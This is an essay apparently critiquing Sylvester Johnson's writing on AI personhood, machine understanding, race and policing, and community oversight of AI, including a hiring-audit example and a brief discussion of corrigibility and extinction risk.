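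Most lawmakers have moved in the opposite direction. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022 and North Dakota did so in 2023. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) prohibits government entities from recognizing it. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that, in FastDemocracy's summary, excludes AI, computer algorithms and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person". Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2. In September 2026 a Kentucky legislator proposed another, which would also stop defendants from using AI to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

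A federal court has also ruled against Stephen Thaler, the creator of DABUS, who wanted to register another of his systems as the author of a picture. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, which leaves that ruling in place. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, notes that the Court gave no comment.

Utah's statute puts AI on one list with bodies of water, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. The list includes much of what Europeans, in Johnson's history of fetishism, mocked Africans for treating as powers. The Regulatory Review reports that Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the list into their own bills and that Washington's sponsor was reacting to a local vote to give a river legal rights. In Ohio, the sponsor of a bill denying that AI can be conscious appealed to the doctrine that humans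 bear God's image, which Christian defenders of slavery had also professed.

### What machine reasoning proves about Searle

In the summer of 2016, Ken Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern, built a system that learned from a few examples to reason about moral dilemmas by analogy. Johnson took this as a sign that defenders of human exceptionalism such as Searle would be left with "empirically falsified hypotheses".

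Searle's best-known argument makes no prediction that an experiment like this could falsify. He imagined himself shut in a room where people pass him questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He follows an English rulebook to choose which shapes to send back, and his replies are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he still understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since a computer does only what he does in the room. The argument already assumes flawless performance, so a machine that performs well does not refute it. Searle is also an odd example of a human exceptionalist, because he thought that brains produce minds through their biology, that many animals have minds, and that humans are themselves machines that think.

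The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

Machine performance has gone far beyond anything Johnson could point to in 2016, mostly through deep learning, the data-hungry method he contrasted with Forbus's. A recent example comes from pure mathematics. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians spent decades trying to find out whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions. In December 2026 Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude that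 it does not always hold. Claude constructed a transformation of a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional relative of ordinary space, that maps no closed subspace into itself except zero and the whole space. Three independent proof-checking programs accepted the argument in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

Machines can produce original reasoning of this order, as Johnson foresaw earlier than most. Searle could still have said that Claude understands Hilbert spaces no better than he understood Chinese. But that answer gets harder to defend as machines achieve more. If no achievement is evidence of understanding, then people's achievements aren't evidence that they understand either, and Searle has to base his belief that they do on the brains that humans share.

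### Claudia Mitchell's arm

At Lafayette College in 2021, Johnson turned the question around and considered people who contain machines. Claudia Mitchell lost an arm in a motorcycle accident. She now has a bionic one that she controls with her brain and that has restored some of her sense of touch. Johnson's argument from her case, as Katsipoutis-Varkanis reported it, has roughly four steps:

1. Mitchell is part machine.
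2. She is fully human.
3. A machine can therefore take part in human subjectivity, meaning a person's experience and point of view.
4. Being a machine therefore does not, by itself, rule out being human.

Johnson was careful about the last step. Asked by his own argument whether machines would literally become human, he answered "Perhaps."

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and they matter for people with prosthetic limbs, whose standing should not depend on what their bodies are made of. According to the Lafayette Humanities Center, Johnson thinks that before society has to decide about machines, it will have to decide whether augmented people can lose their humanness. The third step is the problem. Mitchell's arm contributes to her experience by sending signals to her nervous system, but she is the one who feels the touch. A kidney is also part of a person, and no one concludes from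 this that a kidney could be a person.

The argument would be stronger if it involved replacing the parts that do the thinking. In 1980, Zenon Pylyshyn asked Searle what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's brain cells, one at a time, with chips that did the same work. If the person's mind survived every replacement, the result would be a machine with a mind. Searle later replied that consciousness might fade while the behavior stayed the same. No existing prosthesis provides a test of which of them is right.

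Johnson expects the number of mixed cases to grow. Virginia Tech's *Do You Trust This Robot?* describes an October 2019 talk in which he predicted that in 30 years humans would be "much more enhanced", and asked how democracy would survive when cybernetics and genetic engineering were advancing so much faster than regulation. He did not say how many people would be enhanced or in what way. Mitchell's arm restores something she had lost, but a device that gave its owner abilities other people lack would raise a different problem, because the standing of people who could not afford it might then be in doubt.

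### Ibn Rushd on sensing and knowing

Johnson draws on a distinction from the twelfth-century Andalusian philosopher Ibn Rushd, known to Latin writers as Averroes, that complicates all four arguments. In Virginia Tech's *‘Future Humans, Human Futures’ to explore humanity* (2020), Johnson presented it as the difference between sensing and feeling. A tree might sense light and grow toward it, but Ibn Rushd thought only humans could feel love or happiness. The distinction is instead between sensing and knowing in Clarkson University's announcement of one of Johnson's lectures, *Could a Robot Feel Pain?* (2022), and in Holy Cross' *Can Robots Feel Pain?* (2023).

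The change of word matters a great deal for machines. A system that can solve an old problem in mathematics arguably knows something, but nobody has shown that it feels anything. Pain does not clearly belong on the human side of either contrast. Ibn Rushd followed Aristotle, who held that animals perceive and feel pleasure and pain but have no intellect. On that view, even a very clever robot would need something like an animal's body to feel pain.

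The Holy Cross lecture is known mainly through a student newspaper. Muniz (2023), in *Dr. Sylvester A. Johnson Delivers Lecture on Robotic Feeling*, reports that Johnson quoted Ibn Rushd's statement that the intellect is "neither a body nor a power in a body". This contradicts Johnson's 2016 claim that knowledge is patterned matter. Clarkson University had announced that he would challenge Ibn Rushd's theory, so he was not simply adopting it. But he needs some version of its distinction between intellect and body to ask whether robots feel pain, and his account of information gives him no way to draw one. The missile senses its target, and a hard drive stores a photograph, apparently without any experience.

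Johnson also told the story of Nathan Copeland, who was paralyzed by a spinal injury. Through a chip in his brain, Copeland controlled a robotic hand and felt Barack Obama shake it. The case illustrates Ibn Rushd's distinction, because the hand registered the pressure but Copeland felt the handshake. Johnson's other example was post-traumatic stress, in which people relive an event that is over. This suggests that experience can occur without input from the senses, at least in a brain.

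Johnson's more troubling example, as Muniz reports it, was a man who made advances in gynecology by using enslaved Black women, on the false assumption that they felt less pain than white women. Johnson argued that pain has no objective measure, so power has helped to determine whose pain counts. Like the rest of the colonial history, this is better evidence about the people who judged than about robots. The enslaved women could say that they were in pain, and they had the same nerves as the patients whom doctors believed. The man ignored this evidence, and no comparable evidence exists for a robot.

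Johnson closed by suggesting that perhaps it is "the nature of things to feel". If he meant this literally, feeling would not be enough to make a robot a person, because stones would feel too.

### Who decides, and who loses

At Lafayette, after raising the case of Mitchell, Johnson called the question of machine humanity "ultimately a political one". He expected it to be answered through money, a seizure of power, or accountability to "the people who have the most to lose". His forecast has held up well for legal status, which legislators in several states have settled for reasons ranging from theology to product liability, but their votes cannot determine whether a machine suffers. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade, and it criticizes the state laws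 for having no procedure for revision if the science changes.

A political definition of personhood can also rest on capacities rather than a contest of power. In a 2025 lecture described in MINT Lab's *On AI Personhood Without Sentience*, the philosopher Seth Lazar drew on John Rawls, who defined persons for political purposes by their capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life. Lazar argued that some future AI systems might meet such criteria without being conscious. Hoel and Aguirre reject any such basis for natural personhood, which they reserve for beings with a unified and lasting consciousness. Johnson has not said which capacities a machine would need, so his work offers little help to a citizen trying to decide fairly between these positions.

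Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk think the whole discussion is a mistake. In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), they argue that robots are artifacts through which people act on one another, and so can be neither granted nor denied rights. They think debating robot rights draws attention away from biased software, exploited workers and lost privacy, which harm the least privileged most. Like Johnson, they reject Descartes's division of mind from body. But they draw the opposite conclusion, because they think being human means living a bodily life among other people, which can't be copied onto a disk.

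Johnson shares their priorities. In a passage that Virginia Tech quotes, he warned that people already vulnerable because of race, gender identity, disability or wealth will be marginalized further unless technology changes. That concern does not depend on his speculation about robots that feel, and Birhane and van Dijk could fairly ask why he needs both. His best reply is that the legal status of machines already affects human welfare. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto their AI, and whether they can do so directly affects anyone a machine injures.

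## Policing, inequality and who should govern AI

The killing that prompted Johnson's 2016 essay on machine agency also raised questions about race and the police. On July 7 of that year, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers during a protest in Dallas. Police cornered him in a college building and negotiated for hours. Early the next morning, they attached a pound of C4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge. Sylvester Johnson pointed out that the gunman was the first US citizen the authorities had targeted and killed with a robot on American soil.

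Officers controlled the Dallas robot remotely, as Katsipoutis-Varkanis noted in her report of Johnson's 2021 lecture. In the 2016 essay, however, Johnson called it an AI robot and wondered whether more advanced versions might one day seek absolution for what they had done. The officers made all the decisions, so anyone who objects to the killing has to object to those decisions. The robot mattered because it let them kill the man while staying out of range of his gun. That weakens the most common defense of lethal force, that an officer had to shoot at that moment to save his own life, though police could still argue that the gunman would have killed others.

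### Police militarization and necropolitics

Johnson sees the choice of weapon as the result of a long history. He writes that the FBI began retooling city police in the 1960s to help destroy Black political movements. In his account, this led to SWAT teams and a steady supply of weapons and tactics from the Pentagon. He says police soon treated Black people in general the way they had treated Black activists.

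The historical evidence is stronger for the link to Black politics than for the FBI's leading role. Los Angeles police formed an early SWAT team after the Watts uprising of 1965, and its first major operation was a 1969 raid on the local headquarters of the Black Panther Party. But the team was the department's own idea. Police got much of their military equipment later, after Congress let the Pentagon give them surplus gear for the war on drugs.

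Johnson calls the outcome necropolitics, a term from the Cameroonian theorist Achille Mbembe. Johnson uses it to mean policies of death toward particular populations, with increasingly effective means of carrying them out. The title of his essay, *To Let Live and Make Die*, reverses Foucault's description of modern government as making people live and letting them die.

One improvised killing of a gunman who had just murdered five people in Dallas is weak evidence of such a policy. Johnson contrasts it with how police arrested Dylann Roof, a white man who had murdered Black churchgoers in South Carolina, and put him in a bulletproof vest. But Roof surrendered at a traffic stop, while the Dallas gunman was still armed and threatening to kill. The many studies Johnson mentions, which find large racial disparities in police killings, are better evidence.

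Johnson predicted in the essay that policing would become "deadlier and more asymmetric" as killing machines improved, and that its targets would overwhelmingly be African Americans, Latinos, Muslims and Mexican immigrants. Killings by US police did rise, from fewer than 1,100 in 2016 to more than 1,200 in 2024, according to the research project Mapping Police Violence, and Black Americans were still more than twice as likely as white Americans to be killed by police. But officers with guns killed nearly all of those who died, and US police do not appear to have killed anyone else with a robot by the end of 2025. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill, but reversed the decision about a week later after protests.

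Intelligent machines have so far changed policing more through cameras than through weapons. In 2025 federal regulators made it easier for police to fly drones beyond their operators' sight, and more departments now send one to an emergency before officers arrive. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans, most of them Black, after facial recognition software picked them out. In April, New York police jailed Trevis Williams, a Black man about eight inches taller than the suspect the victim had described. Federal immigration agents also began scanning faces on the street with a phone app, which Illinois and Chicago challenged in court in January 2026. Johnson expected the new technology to kill people, whereas its main effect has been to put them under suspicion, but he was largely right about whom it would harm.

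### Inequality and expendable people

While at Virginia Tech, Johnson told the Association of Research Libraries that radical inequality was the greatest challenge humanity faces. He cited a forecast that digital technologies would add about $100 trillion to the world's output within a decade, with most of the gain going to a few companies in the United States and China. If that figure means annual output, it was far too high, since the world then produced less than $90 trillion a year. But his argument depends on the concentration of wealth, so it would hold for a much smaller sum.

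In Johnson's view, the American prison system treats millions of people as expendable, most of all poor people and racial minorities, and the country will probably treat others the same way once an automated economy has no place for them. Prisons do show that a rich democracy can tolerate the exclusion of millions of people for decades. But they are a weaker guide to what would happen to displaced workers. Large numbers of unemployed accountants and programmers would have political influence that prisoners never had, because most of them could vote, unlike most prisoners.

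Johnson also objected that a few companies own most data. He credited the musician will.i.am with the goal of replacing "data monarchy", in which those companies take all the profit, with a "data democracy" in which ownership is shared more widely. He warned that universities could end up paying billions to "data landlords" for storage, access and analysis. He therefore wanted libraries to help create the new services and share in their value.

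In the same interview, Johnson said that society would have to determine "who or what gets to count as human". He found precedents in racism and colonialism but thought the new technologies also posed unprecedented problems, because machines had never before made decisions about people's lives and genetic engineering would eventually let people design other people.

### Machines as authors

Johnson told the librarians that one of their hardest tasks would be managing knowledge created by "non-human agents". He expected AI systems to produce new research insights and draw their own conclusions. They now do so in mathematics, as Claude's proof about Hilbert spaces showed, which raises the question of who should sign the results.

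Johnson described corporations as "artificial people" who control the relation between information and capital. A company that signed its model's proof could take the credit without anyone having to decide whether the model is a person. Naming the model as an author would show more accurately where the ideas came from. But authors also answer for their mistakes, and a model has no career to lose if a proof is wrong, which is a good reason to keep a human name on the paper. Still, a byline with only human names is misleading when the humans contributed little more than the question. Johnson worried most about who would have access to the new knowledge and who would profit from it, and none of these choices would settle that.

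### Humanists who govern

Johnson proposes that people trained in the humanities help govern technology as well as study it. He wants them involved in its design and regulation because they understand how social power works, and he rejects the claim that the humanities should not solve problems.

Johnson's own account of the history of fetishism is a reason not to expect too much from expertise in the humanities. De Brosses and Hegel, who both wrote about African religion, were learned humanists, yet they supplied arguments for slavery. Johnson also asks for accountability to the most vulnerable people, which would do more to restrain those in charge than training in philosophy would.

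He has spent much of the past decade building programs around these ideas. At Virginia Tech he directed Tech for Humanity, which tried to widen the meaning of "technologist" to include people who understand a technology's effects on society. In August 2020 the Henry Luce Foundation gave $500,000 to Future Humans, Human Futures, a three-year project he led. According to Virginia Tech, the grant was for summer institutes where scholars of religion would work with experts in AI, synthetic biology and cybernetics. The grant also supported English conversation practice for immigrant farmworkers during the pandemic, and a partnership with Do Good X, a program for people starting socially minded businesses.

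Johnson and Timothy Beal, of Case Western Reserve University, later organized a meeting at the Library of Congress for leaders from universities, civic groups, the media and philanthropy. The Henry Luce Foundation described the meeting's subjects as the ethical governance of technology and ways for communities to help shape it. There is little public evidence that any of these programs changed how a company or government agency built a system.

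Johnson also co-founded and runs the Corporation for Public Interest Technology. Public interest technology is the use of design and data for the public good. The company's *State-of-the-Field Landscape Survey* (2024) describes services that firms in this field could sell, such as auditing algorithms for bias and vetting AI software before an organization buys it. The company hopes that "ethically aligned commercialism" will play a larger part in guiding technology.

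Selling ethics to technology companies is a risky way to hold them accountable, because auditors have a reason to please the clients who pay them. The survey acknowledges part of this problem. It says large companies are unlikely to accept adequate limits without outside pressure, and it predicts that regulation will create much of the demand. Some of that regulation is now gone. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the survey cites repeatedly.

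### Why one human in the loop is not enough

In *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"* (2026), Meme Styles, Zameshia Williams, Jose Teran and Johnson propose a form of oversight that begins before regulators usually act. Each signed a separate part, and the Theory of Interrogative Reasoning is Styles's own. Styles founded Measure, a research and activist organization in Austin, Texas.

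A "human in the loop" is a person who checks an AI system's decisions and can override them. *Bringing Communities into the Loop* (Styles and Rangel-Pacheco, 2026) explains why Styles thinks this safeguard can be dangerous. A single reviewer brings their own biases to decisions about a whole community, and may never have suffered the kind of harm the system can cause. Technology workers have asked Styles what skills a person would need to supervise a group of AI agents. She thinks this is the wrong question, because no set of skills would let one person stand in for everyone affected.

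In the essay, Styles traces ethical failures in AI to power, belief and timing. Power is the authority to change or stop a system. Belief matters because an institution may dismiss people's accurate reports of harm as anecdote. Timing matters because a correct warning is of little use once an organization has built its work around the system. Styles therefore wants the people closest to a harm to take part from the beginning and to keep questioning the system after its release.

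In his part of the essay, Johnson argues that regulation cannot do this alone. Laws usually arrive after a system has spread through hiring or policing, and legislators far from the people affected tend to adopt the assumptions of powerful institutions. He does not dismiss technical experts, but he says they should not be the only people with authority to define accuracy or name a problem. He argues that communities need "genuine power to interrupt" a system, and that their closeness to harm should give them standing.

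The theory still depends on the law more than this suggests. An employer can ignore a neighborhood group that tells it to stop using a piece of software. To have the power Johnson describes, the group would need a statute, a contract or enough political pressure to make refusal difficult.

Williams writes that about 409 Austin residents attended five meetings where Measure tried the method in 2025 and 2026, and that the resulting briefs directly informed the city's AI policy recommendations. At the early meetings, Measure taught residents about AI and told them which systems the city was using, something most had not known. Measure is also trying the method with 13 community organizations, each working on a problem it chose. An AI system drafts a statement of the problem, the group checks the draft for stereotypes, invented facts and missing voices, and the system revises it. Williams calls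 the method unproven and says the results are incomplete.

### A hiring example

If a hospital wanted software to rank job applicants, Teran, a technologist at Huston-Tillotson University in Austin, would bring in affected people before anyone trained the model. Those people would ask who benefits, who bears the risk and how else success could be defined. If the hospital defined a good employee as one who stayed for two years, residents might point out that many people quit because no bus runs after the night shift. A model trained on that definition could learn to rank applicants from their neighborhood lower.

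During development, the same people would test the software on realistic applications and report problems. The hospital would then introduce it in stages, with scheduled reviews and thresholds that could trigger a pause. Suppose the software recommended interviews for 20 percent of white applicants (100 of 500) and 12 percent of Black applicants (36 of 300). The Black applicants' rate would be 60 percent of the white applicants' rate, below the 80 percent that US regulators have long used as a warning sign of discrimination. A reviewer who approves candidates one at a time could easily miss the pattern.

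However, a routine statistical audit would detect it, and New York City already requires bias audits for some hiring software. The residents would add what they know about the buses, which no audit of selection rates would reveal, and the authority to make the hospital act on that knowledge.

The hospital would first have to decide who counts as the community. The people with the most at stake include rejected applicants, current staff and patients. If the hospital chose the representatives, it could pick agreeable ones. Open meetings favor people with free evenings, and even 409 residents are a tiny part of a city of nearly a million. Before the software has harmed anyone, somebody also has to guess who will be closest to the harm.

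These groups may disagree. Applicants might want the hospital to drop a test that screens out capable people, while nurses might defend it because they have to rely on whoever gets the job. Teran proposes structured discussion and shared power to decide what counts as evidence, but gives no rule for settling disputes that discussion doesn't resolve. Choosing members by lot, publishing their reasons and allowing appeals would help. Johnson's history of Liberia is a warning, because the settlers had suffered exclusion and still excluded the people they governed.

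Styles mentions people who cannot buy a home in the neighborhood they prefer because "the data doesn't support it". Pausing a mortgage lender's software could protect them, but it could also delay loans for other families with just as little money. Because interrupting a system can also do harm, whoever has the power to do it should have to answer for how they use it.

### Human-centered technology and an unstable category

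Johnson has long called for "human-centered" technology while doubting that "human" is a stable category. The website of *Future Humans-Human Futures*, his Luce-funded project at Virginia Tech, includes both a promise of a human-centered approach and the question of whether new technology means "the end of humanity as a meaningful identity". It is hard to know whom human-centered technology should serve if nobody can say who is human.

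The difficulty is smaller than it looks for most of Johnson's aims, because a category with uncertain edges can still have clear cases. People whom police arrest after a false facial recognition match are clear cases. In practice, Johnson uses "human-centered" to mean that technology should serve all people and not sacrifice those with the least power. The project pays special attention to groups excluded from democratic society because of race, sexuality, gender identity or disability.

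But the slogan could fail in the future he imagines. If a machine could suffer, technology that served only humans would not take its suffering into account, and the word "human" would again exclude a being that could be wronged. Technology centered on everyone who can be harmed would avoid this, but it would require a theory of machine experience, which Johnson has not supplied. It would also have to include animals, which he says little about.

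### Alignment and extinction

Johnson does not appear to have taken a detailed public position on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, or on whether AI could cause human extinction. The closest source is the survey by the Corporation for Public Interest Technology, which includes a statement from him but has no byline. The survey says that extinction risk is still seriously debated, and criticizes large companies for using the idea to attract investment and present themselves as the right people to control the danger. It takes cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction seriously but warns that too much attention to them can hide discrimination and exploited labor. It also says that AI should be aligned both with human intentions and with values that favor a more just world.

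Companies can profit from talking about a real danger, so their motives are weak evidence about how likely extinction is. Whose values a system should follow is a good question, but a system might also fail to follow anyone's. The survey's glossary includes "corrigibility", meaning that people can correct an AI system or shut it down. Johnson's hope that communities could interrupt harmful systems depends on this property, because a neighborhood panel's legal right to stop a system would be useless if engineers could not stop it.

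Syed Mustafa Ali, a scholar at the Open University in Britain, is more radical. In *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, Ali (2024) argues that race and religion developed together, and that the Crusades gave Europeans a template for later conquest. He uses the anticolonial thinker Frantz Fanon's idea of a "line of the human", which colonizers drew between white people and everyone else. He thinks AI and the hope of enhancing humans are signs that this line is moving.

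In Ali's account, powerful people are putting AI in the position God once held, as a ruler over human life. He sees this as an apocalyptic response to "White Crisis", the anxiety caused by challenges to white dominance. Johnson wants to govern AI and sell services that improve it, but Ali asks whether AI can be decolonized at all, because he considers it itself a form of white supremacy.

Ali may be right that Christian ideas about the end of the world have shaped how people talk about AI. That would explain the imagery but would not show how likely a catastrophe is, and an AI system that killed everyone would also kill the people colonialism had harmed. He is more convincing about who has the power to refuse limits. He blames powerful states for the UN's failure to agree on a treaty banning autonomous weapons. One of the two states he names is China, whose role is hard to explain as a defense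 of whiteness. The simpler explanation, which applies to both Beijing and Washington, is that governments able to build such weapons do not want to give them up.
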